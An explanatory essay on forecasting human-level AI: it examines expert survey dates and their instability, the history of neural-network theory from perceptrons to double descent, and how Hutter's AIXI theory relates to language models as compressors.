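Occupations are made of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation. The forecast date for all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks, but it was 104 years later in the 2022 survey and 69 years later in 2023. Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. But the researchers assigned the questions at random, and with groups this large (1,714 and 774 people in 2023), chance differences between the groups can't explain such a gap.

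Grace and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The people asked about occupations had just considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, which may have made automating every occupation look harder. They may have pictured physical work that people asked about tasks did not. They may also have estimated when businesses would adopt the machines, despite an instruction to consider only what was feasible. Only the people asked about tasks were asked to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

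Forecast dates change even when researchers only reword the question. They asked half the respondents for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and gave the other half fixed dates and asked for the chance by each. Both methods measure the same forecast, but in 2023 the first group put a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks 17 years away, while the second group's answers implied 34 years. The published date of 2047 weights the two equally, because nobody knows which method is more accurate.

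Expertise affected the dates less than the wording of the question did. In 2016, neither seniority nor number of citations predicted a researcher's date, but where they had studied as an undergraduate did. The group date was 30 years away for those who had studied in Asia and 74 for those who had studied in North America. It seems unlikely that Asian universities had evidence about AI that North American ones lacked. Most respondents probably had no worked-out estimate and produced one on the spot.

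### When the dates moved

Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, OpenAI released the early large language model GPT-2, a program called Pluribus beat leading professionals at poker, and investors put billions of dollars into AI. Over the same period, the experts' date for all tasks moved one year earlier, while their date for all occupations moved 26 years later.

A survey fourteen months after the 2022 one put the date for all tasks 13 years earlier and the date for all occupations 48 years earlier. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, its competitors released their own chatbots, and prominent people signed two public letters about the dangers of AI. Respondents from the original two conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else, so the wider pool of respondents does not seem to explain the change. The dates for the 32 specific tasks that appeared in both surveys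 came forward by only one year on average.

The experts were right to react to ChatGPT, because it was real evidence. But the surveys were of little use as a warning, since their results barely changed while engineers were developing the technology and shifted substantially only once the public was using it.

The writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, suspects that many respondents pick a number of years rather than a date. They may say "six years" to mean that a problem is hard but not hopeless, and that answer would suit them as well in 2022 as in 2016. Their forecast dates would then slip by a year every year, whereas dates that people firmly believed in would not change until something new happened. Alexander compared the 2016 and 2022 answers for the 32 tasks and found a median slip of three years over the six-year gap, halfway between what the two explanations predict.

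He also found that the 2022 respondents were poorly informed about the current state of AI. They predicted that AI would play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although his three graders judged that Pluribus had reached that level in 2019. They also predicted that AI would need four to ten years to perform five tasks that ChatGPT performed about three months after the survey closed.

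### The dates given in 2026

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. The median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Most of the panel's superforecasters had ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a government-sponsored forecasting tournament (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

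Those dates concern "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which the institute defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90% of the occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks and cost at most five times as much as a human. Panelists dated AGI indirectly, by estimating the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that it exists, and then the year in which this would happen if it did.

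The dates look earlier than they are because they assume that agreement comes before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance and, if it happened, a 50% chance of it coming by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives an overall chance of 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so an even chance falls in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because the medians for separate questions may come from different people. It is still later than the 2023 survey's date of 2047, even though that survey also covered physical work and came before two and a half years of rapid progress. The two surveys asked different experts different questions, so the later date doesn't show that anyone now expects human-level AI to take longer. When the institute asked its panel again after nine months how large AI's impact would be by 2040, the answers were higher.

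Some leaders of AI laboratories give much earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that credible forecasters, including such leaders, expected AGI within one to four years. Sarma and colleagues define AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work, across many fields, at least as well as people can.

Part of the gap is due to the difference between "most" and "every". *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. Their median estimate was 25 years for an even chance that AI could automate 90% of the tasks people are paid to do, and 50 years for 99%.

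Definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organization and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions. Laboratory leaders are worth listening to because they see unreleased models, but they also raise money on the expectation of rapid progress, which is a reason to discount their dates. They also give these dates in public, and public predictions in the older data tended to be early.

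### Reading a date

Individual forecasters have moved their dates back and forth together. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) found that the forecasters it tracked mostly moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, but only one did in 2025. Every one of them who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The writer linked these shifts to whichever companies were dominating the news.

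Experts can rationally revise their dates together, since they all saw the same events. But a good forecaster should avoid revisions whose direction was predictable. Someone who says 2045 today but expects to say 2035 next year already has a reason to give a date earlier than 2045. The reversals don't prove that anyone made this mistake, but they suggest that an expert's date depends a good deal on the month in which the expert gave it. They also suggest that changes in the dates are mostly a delayed response to news that an outsider could have followed directly.

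The long record of failure also doesn't show whether today's dates are too early or too late. Human-level AI did not arrive by Good's date of 1978, by Simon's date of 1980, or within the 20 years that 27% of the computer scientists gave in 1972. These forecasts were all too early, but until human-level AI arrives, only forecasts that are too early can be shown to be wrong. A 1972 forecast of 200 years may have been much further from the truth, but nobody can mark it wrong until the machines exist.

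## Deep learning: a breakthrough that theory did not foresee

Neural networks began to dominate AI in 2012. That year, Müller and Bostrom started a survey in which experts ranked neural networks only fourth among promising lines of research. Mathematicians had by then been proving theorems about these networks for more than forty years. Some of the theorems seemed to rule out the breakthrough, while others seemed to suggest it would happen.

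### What Minsky and Papert proved

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to classify simple images. Learning took place only in the last step, where a single unit weighted the signals from fixed detectors to produce a yes-or-no output. In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that machines of this kind cannot do certain simple tasks.

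The best-known example is "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and is 0 otherwise. Suppose a single unit multiplies the inputs by weights *w₁* and *w₂*, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is greater than a threshold *t*. To compute XOR, it must meet four conditions:

- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ *t*.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so *w₁* > *t*.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so *w₂* > *t*.
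- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so *w₁* + *w₂* ≤ *t*.

The two middle conditions imply that *w₁* + *w₂* is greater than 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *w₁* + *w₂* is also greater than *t*, which contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so training cannot find any that do.

One extra layer solves the problem in all four cases. One hidden unit outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and another outputs 1 only if both are. A final unit subtracts the second output from the first and outputs 1 if the result is greater than one half.

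In the book's main theorem, Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron cannot tell whether an image has an odd or even number of black points unless at least one of its detectors looks at every point. XOR is the two-point case. This theorem also stops applying when a network has more layers. For an image of 1,000 points, 999 small XOR networks can find the answer by combining two values at a time until one remains.

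Minsky and Papert knew that networks with more layers could do more, but nobody had a good way to train them. They wrote only a few lines about such networks in their book, giving their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and saying that confirming or rejecting it was an important research problem. O'Toole (2026), in *(Multilayer Perceptrons) Our Intuitive Judgment That the Extension Is Sterile*, calls this view the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. That may be too strong, but the view was a guess that the book's proofs did not support.

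### Whether the book slowed the field

Minsky said in 1981 that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before he and Papert published *Perceptrons*, and that the book had put a stop to them. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) admitted to "some hostility" behind their research, partly because he and Minsky thought that money was going to misleading applications of networks. He also wrote that the AI community had taken the book as proof that neural networks were universally bad, although more than half of it was about what perceptrons can do.

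The timing suggests that the book had a smaller effect. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had moved on to signal processing by the mid-1960s, and the group at the Stanford Research Institute stopped in 1966 when its funding ran out. Marvin Denicoff, an official at the US Navy office that funded Rosenblatt, recalled that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before the book appeared. Rosenblatt died in 1971. Widrow thought the proofs were good mathematics but irrelevant to the more complex networks that he and others were already studying. The book probably sped up a decline that had already begun, and may have made it harder to reverse.

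It's also unclear how much the field could have achieved without the book. In the comments on *the perceptron controversy*, an online history of the episode, a computer engineer argued that the hardware for large networks would have been unaffordable. Another commenter estimated that magnetic-core machines of the 1960s could have performed about 100 million operations a second. At that speed, training TD-Gammon, a successful backgammon network of the 1990s, would have taken two or three days. But nobody in the 1960s was using the training method it needed.

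That method, backpropagation, works out how much each connection in every layer contributed to the error. It became popular in 1986, when David Rumelhart and colleagues used it to train networks with hidden layers. One of their networks learned XOR after 2,232 repetitions. Papert wrote that such demonstrations could easily have been run in 1970, that they were all toy-sized, and that no theoretical analysis showed they would still work at a realistic size. He was right that there was no such analysis, but he and Minsky also believed that networks scale very badly, which turned out to be wrong.

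In 1969, Minsky and Papert's proofs were a reliable sign that one kind of network was a dead end. Their book also stated which machines the theorems covered, so an outsider could check whether they applied to other kinds of network.

### The universal approximation theorem

Twenty years later, theory seemed to favor neural networks. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik and two colleagues, published proofs that a network with one hidden layer can approximate practically any function. Take any continuous function *f* of several inputs, each between 0 and 1, and any tolerance *ε*, however small. Then some network of the form

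*G*(*x*) = *a₁σ*(*w₁*·*x* + *b₁*) + … + *a_Nσ*(*w_N*·*x* + *b_N*)

stays within *ε* of *f*(*x*) for every possible input *x*. Here *N* is the number of hidden units, *σ* is a smooth step that rises from 0 to 1, and the *a*'s, *w*'s and *b*'s are the network's parameters.

The theorem proves that some finite *N* is enough, but *N* could be impractically large. A crude way to approximate a function is to divide each input's range into ten parts and store one value for each combination. That takes 10 values for one input and 100 for two. For a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels, it takes 10⁷⁸⁴, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The theorem does not rule out that a network would need a comparable number of units. Hoogland (2023), in *The shallow reality of 'deep learning theory'*, objects that such results are too general because they "do not constrain efficiency".

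The theorem also does not show whether training will find the right parameters. Training may end at a poor solution even if a good one exists. It uses a limited set of examples rather than *f* itself, so a network can match every example and be wrong everywhere else.

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) proved that a simple two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* parameters can reproduce any set of labels on *n* examples made of *d* numbers each. For 50,000 small color images of 3,072 numbers each, that is about 103,000 parameters. Such a network could memorize every label and still do no better than chance on new images.

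The theorem was therefore a weak signal of the breakthrough. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can also approximate any continuous function, and nobody took this as evidence that they would soon be able to perform tasks such as face recognition. Researchers had also known since the 1940s that networks of simple units can compute any logical function, so few of them probably doubted that layered networks were powerful in principle. The breakthrough came in 2012, 23 years after the theorem, and neural networks were out of fashion for much of that time.

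### Overfitting and the VC bound

The theory most relevant to large networks was about generalization, which means doing well on new examples after learning from old ones. The main danger is overfitting. Suppose ten measurements lie roughly along a straight line, with small random errors. A line will miss most of them slightly but predict the next one well. A wiggly enough curve can pass through all ten, but because it also fits the random errors, it may be badly wrong between the points.

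From the late 1960s, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis worked out how flexible a method can be before its flexibility becomes a danger. Their measure, the VC dimension, is the largest number of points that the method can label in every possible way. It is three for a straight line that separates yes from no on a flat surface, because a line can split three well-placed points in all eight ways but can't do this for any four. In XOR, for example, no line separates the two corners of a square that should be 1 from the two that should be 0.

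If *h* is the VC dimension and *n* is the number of training examples, then with 95% probability a standard form of the bound is

error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + √( [*h*(ln(2*n*/*h*) + 1) + ln 80] / *n* ).

With 50,000 examples and *h* equal to 100, the last term is about 0.13. A model that is wrong on 5% of its training examples will therefore be wrong on at most about 18% of new ones. With *h* equal to 50,000, the last term is 1.3, so the upper limit on the error rate is above 100% and holds for any model.

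For neural networks, the VC dimension grows with the number of parameters, so VC bounds usually give no useful guarantee for a network with more parameters than examples. According to *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 essay, anyone who took these bounds as realistic estimates of performance would have expected even a network of 100,000 parameters to be useless on new data.

Many people did read them roughly that way. A standard textbook advised that a model with no training error "will typically generalize poorly", and Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, noted that this view was still widely accepted. Some of this trust in theory was justified. In CBMM's *Is the theory of Deep Learning relevant to applications?* (2020), a panel discussion at an MIT research center, the theorist Lorenzo Rosasco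 described the years around 2005 as golden. Theorists could analyze the methods then in practical use, and the mathematics was precise enough to guide the design of those methods.

### The 2012 ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs. From 2010 its organizers ran a yearly contest in which programs sorted images into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per image, and its error was the share of images for which all five were wrong. The winning error was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto won with a neural network whose error was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The network had about 60 million parameters and was trained on 1.2 million images, or about 50 parameters per image.

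The jump was small by AI Impacts' measure. The winning error had fallen by 2.4 points the year before, so a fall of 10.5 points was a little over four years of progress in one year, or about three years ahead of the trend, though two earlier contests are very little to base a trend on. The design was also close to that of networks from the 1990s, with some refinements and far more data and compute, so one could argue that the breakthrough was an old idea that had finally become practical.

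Nobody seems to have recorded a probability for this result in advance, so the best evidence of what computer-vision researchers expected is what they worked on. Most were designing image features by hand, such as patterns of edges, and feeding them to a simpler learning algorithm. Hinton and two other pioneers of neural networks, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, later recalled that mainstream researchers had largely abandoned them in the late 1990s because people thought it was not feasible to learn useful features with little prior knowledge. Even after the contest, researchers argued over whether the result would carry over to other vision tasks.

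A public experimental result had already hinted at the breakthrough. In 2011 a neural network won a contest in recognizing German traffic signs and made fewer mistakes than people did. Following such contests would have given an outsider better warning than following the theorems.

### An experiment with random labels

After 2012, theorists tried to explain why such networks did not overfit. One explanation was that training reaches only a small, simple part of what a network could represent, so its effective flexibility is low. Another was that regularization, a set of techniques that discourage complicated solutions, prevented overfitting. According to *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, theorists in early 2016 were cautiously optimistic that one of these ideas would produce useful bounds.

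Zhang and colleagues tested them with a simple experiment. They took CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories with 50,000 for training, and replaced every label with a random one. A picture of a frog might now have the label "truck". There was nothing left to learn, so a network could do well on the training images only by memorizing them. They then trained ordinary networks in the ordinary way. These are the results with regularization switched off:

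| Network | Parameters | Labels | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (designed for images) | 1.6 million | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Inception | 1.6 million | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 1.2 million | true | 100% | 50.51% |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 1.2 million | random | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time. Memorizing the random labels took only a small multiple of the usual training time. On ImageNet, a larger network learned more than 95% of about a million random labels.

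These results undercut the explanation based on simplicity. A classical bound depends on the type of network, the training procedure and the number of examples. Randomizing the labels changed none of these, so the same bound must hold for both random and true labels. With random labels, Inception's accuracy was 90 percentage points lower on new images than on old ones, so a valid bound must allow for a gap at least that large. With the true labels, the gap was only 14 points, and the theory could not explain why. It also could not explain why Inception did so much better than the plain network, when both could memorize nearly everything.

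Regularization did not explain the results either. Two common regularization techniques helped, raising Inception's accuracy on new images from 85.75% to 89.05%, but the network also generalized without them.

The experiment needed little compute but had a large effect on theorists. *Why Don't Today's Deep Nets Overfit to Their Training Data?*, a commentary on the work, describes its title question as the one that came to drive deep learning theory. Theorists responded with bounds that took the data into account, but another negative result in 2019 set that program back too, as *the other paper that killed deep learning theory* recounts.

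### Double descent

In the textbook account of overfitting, a model's error on new examples follows a U-shaped curve, falling and then rising as the model gets more flexible. Belkin and colleagues tested much larger models and found that the error falls a second time, a pattern they called double descent.

In one experiment they trained a simple two-layer network on 10,000 handwritten digits and varied its number of adjustable features. The error on new digits followed the U-shape at first and peaked at 10,000 features, where the model could only just fit every training example and did no better than guessing on new ones. With more features the error fell again, eventually below the lowest point of the U.

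Belkin and colleagues explain the peak by the number of solutions that fit the examples. When a model has barely enough features to fit every example, almost no solutions do so, and the one that training produces is usually contorted. With many more features, countless solutions fit the examples perfectly, and the training method tends to produce a smooth one. They illustrated this by fitting ten points on a graph. The size of the solution, a rough measure of how contorted it was, was about 695 with 40 features and about 159 with 4,000.

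This account is plausible but incomplete. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) that no general theorem connects the smoothness of an individual solution with success on new data. Theorists have proposed many other explanations since 2021.

Researchers could have noticed double descent much earlier. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites related work from 1989 onward, some of it in physics journals. Belkin and colleagues suggest several reasons most people missed it. Classical statistics mostly dealt with a small, fixed set of features. Practitioners usually applied regularization or stopped training early, and both can hide the peak. The peak is also narrow, so anyone who tried only a few network sizes could easily miss it.

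### In defense of the theorists

None of this showed that the theorems were wrong. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that a learning method can have a guarantee that holds for every possible source of data if and only if its flexibility is limited. A very flexible network can't have such a guarantee, because it will fail on some sources. Zhang's networks failed completely on one of these, randomly labeled images. Photographs with their true labels are much easier, and the theorems left open whether a large network would succeed on them.

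Some theorists had even found reasons for hope. In 1998 Peter Bartlett proved a bound for certain networks that depended on the size of their weights rather than their number, so a huge network could in principle generalize well. Zhang and colleagues call this an important result, although it does not apply to the type of unit that they and most others used by 2016.

The mistake was to assume that a method without a theoretical guarantee would not work. Experts made it too, since the advice against fitting the training data perfectly came from a textbook by leading statisticians. That advice was sound for many of the methods they knew, and it still is for some. But the guarantee was about as likely to be missing whether or not large networks would work, so its absence was weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. Researchers had to build and test such a network to find out whether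 it would work.

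## AIXI: a complete theory of intelligence that gave no date

The theorems about overfitting concerned particular methods of learning. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter attempted a more ambitious task when he mathematically defined an ideal agent, now known as AIXI. An agent here is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Hutter's definition is about as complete a theory of intelligence as anyone has written down, so if theoretical progress signals breakthroughs, it should have given some warning of them.

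### Solomonoff induction

AIXI builds on a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. To predict the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s, the method considers every computer program whose output begins with that string. Each program gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits, and the prediction is a weighted vote. Every extra bit halves a program's weight, so simple explanations count most, but any explanation that fits the data keeps some influence.

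As a toy example, suppose that the data are 010101 and that only three programs reproduce them. The lengths are made up.

| Program | Length | Weight | Next digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 forever | 5 bits | 16/512 | 0 |
| Print 010101, then 1s forever | 8 bits | 2/512 | 1 |
| Repeat 0101011 forever | 9 bits | 1/512 | 1 |

The weights add up to 19/512, so the chance that the next digit is 0 is 16/19, or about 84%. If it turns out to be 1, the first program is ruled out, and the other two have weights in a ratio of two to one. They predict different digits after that, and the chance of another 1 is about 67%.

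The full method uses infinitely many programs. If a program of *K* bits generates the data, a forecaster who always picks the digit with more weight behind it is guaranteed to make at most *K* mistakes, however long the data go on. After each mistake, the programs that predicted the wrong digit drop out, and they held at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1, so after *n* mistakes at most 2^(−*n*) is left. The program that generates the data never drops out and keeps its weight of 2^(−*K*), so *n* can't exceed *K*.

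A program's length depends on the programming language, but the choice of language hardly matters for prediction. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that switching languages changes the number of errors only by a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages.

No computer can carry out the method exactly. Some programs run forever without printing another digit, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all of them. A computer can only improve its estimates of the weights, and it can never calculate how close they are to the true values.

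### Adding actions and rewards

In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter extended Solomonoff's forecaster, which only observes and predicts, into an agent that also chooses actions. In each cycle, the agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. It starts with no information about its world except that some program could generate it.

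Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, wrote the whole agent in one line. In slightly adapted notation, the action in cycle *k* is

*aₖ* = argmax(*aₖ*) Σ(*oₖrₖ*) … max(*aₘ*) Σ(*oₘrₘ*) {*rₖ* + … + *rₘ*} × Σ(*q*) 2^(−ℓ(*q*))

The parentheses after each max and Σ show what it ranges over.

- *k* is the current cycle and *m* is the last cycle of the agent's life.
- *aₖ*, *oₖ* and *rₖ* are the action, observation and reward in cycle *k*.
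- *q* is a program that might be the agent's world. The last sum includes only programs that respond to the actions *a₁* to *aₘ* with exactly the observations and rewards *o₁r₁* to *oₘrₘ*.
- ℓ(*q*) is the length of *q* in bits, in a programming language fixed in advance.
- Each max picks the best action, and each Σ before the curly brackets averages over the ways the world might respond. Argmax means the action that achieves the maximum.

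The last sum is Solomonoff's weighting, and the curly brackets hold the total future reward. The alternating max and Σ resemble a chess player's reasoning about moves and replies, continued to the end of the agent's life.

Suppose one cycle is left and two programs fit everything AIXI has observed so far. Under the 5-bit program, pressing the left button earns 1 and pressing the right button earns nothing. Under the 8-bit program, left earns nothing and right earns 10. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so the probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. Left earns 0.89 on average and right earns 1.11, so AIXI presses right, although it will probably get nothing.

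Hutter argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. One argument is that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every computable world and better in at least one. Another uses the definition of intelligence that he published in 2007 with his former student Shane Legg, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They measured it by averaging an agent's expected reward over all computable worlds, with more weight on simpler ones. AIXI maximizes this average, so it gets the highest possible score.

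### The choice of programming language

Fifteen years after the first paper, Hutter helped undermine much of this. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every agent is Pareto optimal, including one that does nothing. For any agent and any rival that behaves differently, there is a computable world that, once their actions differ, gives the agent reward forever and the rival none. So no rival can do at least as well as the agent in every computable world.

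They also showed that AIXI's intelligence depends on the programming language. For any fixed rule of behavior, however foolish, there is a possible world that is ordinary until the agent breaks the rule and gives no reward from then on. In a contrived language, this trap has a very short program, and in one version of their construction AIXI gives it a probability of 99%. Breaking the rule is then worth at most 0.0099 on a scale from 0 to 1, so AIXI obeys as long as it expects more than 0.01 from obeying. While it obeys, the trap looks the same as an ordinary world, so the 99% never falls. If the rule is to predict every third binary digit correctly and the rest incorrectly, AIXI is right only a third of the time, which is worse than guessing by coin flip.

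This can't happen to Solomonoff's forecaster, who sees the right answer after every guess. An agent learns only about the actions it tries.

The defense that no sensible person would choose such a language is hard to make precise, because nobody has found a principled definition of a natural one. Leike and Hutter point out that requiring a short translator to some reference language just moves the problem to the choice of reference language. Another remedy is to make the agent explore more, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also recommends. But one agent of this kind has to try actions that it predicts will be extremely harmful or dangerous.

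### What an observer in 2005 could have concluded

Someone reading Hutter's work around 2005 had none of those objections to draw on. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) called the theory "parameter-free" and offered it as a definition of the AI problem, which he thought nobody had properly defined. The theory assumed unlimited computing power. It gave readers some reason to think that general intelligence has a short mathematical description, but no information about how much computing power a practical version would need.

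Hutter did describe a version of AIXI that a computer could run. It considers only programs of up to *l* bits, runs each for at most *t* steps, and takes time on the order of *t* × 2^*l*. If *l* is 100 bits, the length of about a dozen typed characters, 2^*l* is about 10^30. Even if *t* were 1, a machine that performed 10^20 operations a second would need about 400 years. If computing power doubled every year, *l* could grow by only one bit a year, so a forecast based on the theory would have given an absurd date, thousands of years away, for a program the length of a short paragraph.

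The year the theory appeared wasn't informative either. Its main ingredients were Solomonoff's method and the mathematics of sequential decisions, which Richard Bellman had published in 1957. A clever mathematician could have combined them in the late 1960s, more than half a century before human-level AI. The theory didn't depend on any engineering advance of the 1990s, so its arrival was about equally likely whether or not human-level AI was near, which means a likelihood ratio close to 1.

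A sensible observer would therefore have left any forecast date unchanged, but might have taken the theory as a hint that better general-purpose prediction would be major progress toward intelligence. Hutter acted on this idea himself. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Marcus Hutter*, he launched a 50,000-euro prize in 2006 for compressing human knowledge, on the grounds that compressing well requires predicting well. In 2012, Hutter wrote that it is "virtually impossible to predict the future rate of progress", though he expected the theory to speed up the field.

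By then there were working approximations of AIXI. The best of them, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaced the set of all programs with a mixture of much simpler predictors, and sampled possible futures instead of checking every one. It learned tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and a version of Pac-Man by trial and error, without being given the rules. Hutter wrote that it would be sensational if a single algorithm could learn hundreds of arcade games this way, and thought a variant of MC-AIXI-CTW might do it. In 2015 the AI company DeepMind published a single method that learned 49 Atari games. Joel Veness, who had led the work on MC-AIXI-CTW, was a co-author, but the method relied on a deep neural network.

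### Where Legg's date came from

DeepMind is the clearest case of AIXI's influence, which came through people. Legg wrote his doctoral thesis under Hutter, founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, and recruited Hutter in 2019. Legg is also known for an early forecast of human-level AI, but AIXI did not give him the date.

Legg's forecast came before his work on AIXI and led him to it. According to TIME's 2023 profile, he made the forecast while working as a software engineer, after reading a book by Ray Kurzweil, and took it seriously enough to return to university, where he began his doctorate in 2003.

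Legg (2009) explained his reasoning in a blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. He said he had been predicting "roughly human level AGI in the year 2025" for ten years. When he tried to be more precise, his mode (the most likely year) was still about 2025, but his expected value (the probability-weighted average) was 2028. He gave a 90% chance that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036, and added that skeptics would deny it had arrived.

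In the post, Legg discusses supercomputers, neuroscience and neural networks but never mentions AIXI. He predicted that the fastest machine would reach about 10^18 operations a second by 2020. The fastest machine that year reached a little under half that speed, and the first to pass 10^18 did so in 2022. He thought computing power would soon stop being the obstacle, and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. He also wrote that his expected year had moved to 2028 because he had worked out his beliefs more carefully, not because he had become more pessimistic. His years of proving theorems about ideal agents had apparently not changed the date.

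In the comments, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that to give such a narrow range, Legg needed to explain why other experts disagreed. Legg answered that very few people followed neuroscience, AI and the growth of computing power together, and that those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates. He conceded that this was probably a biased sample.

At the end of 2011 he left the forecast unchanged, as "a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025". A log-normal distribution has a long tail of late dates, so its mean is later than its median. Counting from the end of 2011, those figures imply a 50% chance by about 2027, slightly earlier than the 2028 usually given in summaries of his view.

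In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, an October 2023 interview, Patel asked Legg how he had arrived at the estimate so early. Legg said Kurzweil had persuaded him that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. Algorithms that could exploit this growth would become increasingly valuable, so people would look for them and probably find them. Legg expected big things to start happening in the 2020s, when systems could be trained on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. Unlike many forecasters who extrapolate computing power, he gave a reason to expect the necessary ideas, though an incentive to find algorithms doesn't guarantee that they can be found soon.

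Legg now makes a more specific forecast. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he put a 50% chance on reaching "minimal AGI" by that year, meaning an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expected "full AGI", which would also cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. The 2028 date is close, although people may well argue about whether the forecast came true.

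### Language models as compressors

The theory may still have pointed in the right direction. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and arithmetic coding can use those probabilities to compress the text. A piece assigned probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits, so one with a 50% chance takes 1 bit and one with a 1 in 1,024 chance takes 10. Training a language model minimizes the average of this quantity, so it also makes the model a better compressor, even when compression isn't the goal.

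*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) tested how general this ability is by compressing a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, photograph fragments and recorded speech. The table gives the compressed size as a share of the original, so lower is better.

| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, counting the compressor's own size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general purpose) | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% | 32.3% |
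| PNG (made for images) | 42.9% | 58.5% | 32.2% | 42.9% |
| FLAC (made for audio) | 89.5% | 61.9% | 30.9% | 89.5% |
| Small network trained on Wikipedia | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% | 17.7% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% | 14,008.3% |

(The paper's abstract gives 43.4% and 16.4% for Chinchilla on images and speech.)

Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model trained mainly on text, compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC. A small network trained only on Wikipedia more than doubled the size of the image and speech data when used to compress them. A general predictor of the kind Solomonoff described would do well on text, images and speech, and Chinchilla came much closer to doing so than the small network.

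Legg thinks the theory has held up well, and told Patel that events were "very aligned" with his thesis. AIXI relies mainly on an excellent sequence predictor, and adding search and a reward signal turns it into a general agent. He expected developers to extend language models in the same way. Reasoning models, which add a reward signal, came into wide use about a year later, so he was not just fitting the theory to past events. Some evidence also suggests that the idea influenced people who built language models. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* describes a 2023 talk in which Ilya Sutskever used compression to explain why learning from unlabeled data works, an idea he dated to 2016, before OpenAI's first GPT model.

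People probably noticed the resemblance mostly afterwards. The link between prediction and compression goes back to Claude Shannon's work in 1948, so it didn't depend on Solomonoff's or Hutter's work. Hutter co-wrote the Chinchilla study, but it appeared after ChatGPT. DeepMind was also well placed to build a huge text predictor in the early 2010s, if the theory had clearly implied that this should come first. Instead it became known for programs that learned games through reward, and OpenAI made large language models famous.

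The match is also loose. Solomonoff's method favors short programs, but Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 gigabytes, and counting them makes its compressed text 140 times the size of the original. Delétang and colleagues mention that one could instead count the short training script and have the receiver repeat the training. According to *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?*, it also came up during Sutskever's talk that the order of the data matters when engineers train a network but not in the ideal theory.

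The theory deserves some credit for identifying prediction as central when much of the field was working on other things. But it would have been just as consistent with the results if the winning predictor had been the mixture of simple models inside MC-AIXI-CTW. Someone who accepted the whole theory in 2010 would still have needed experiments to learn which predictor would work.

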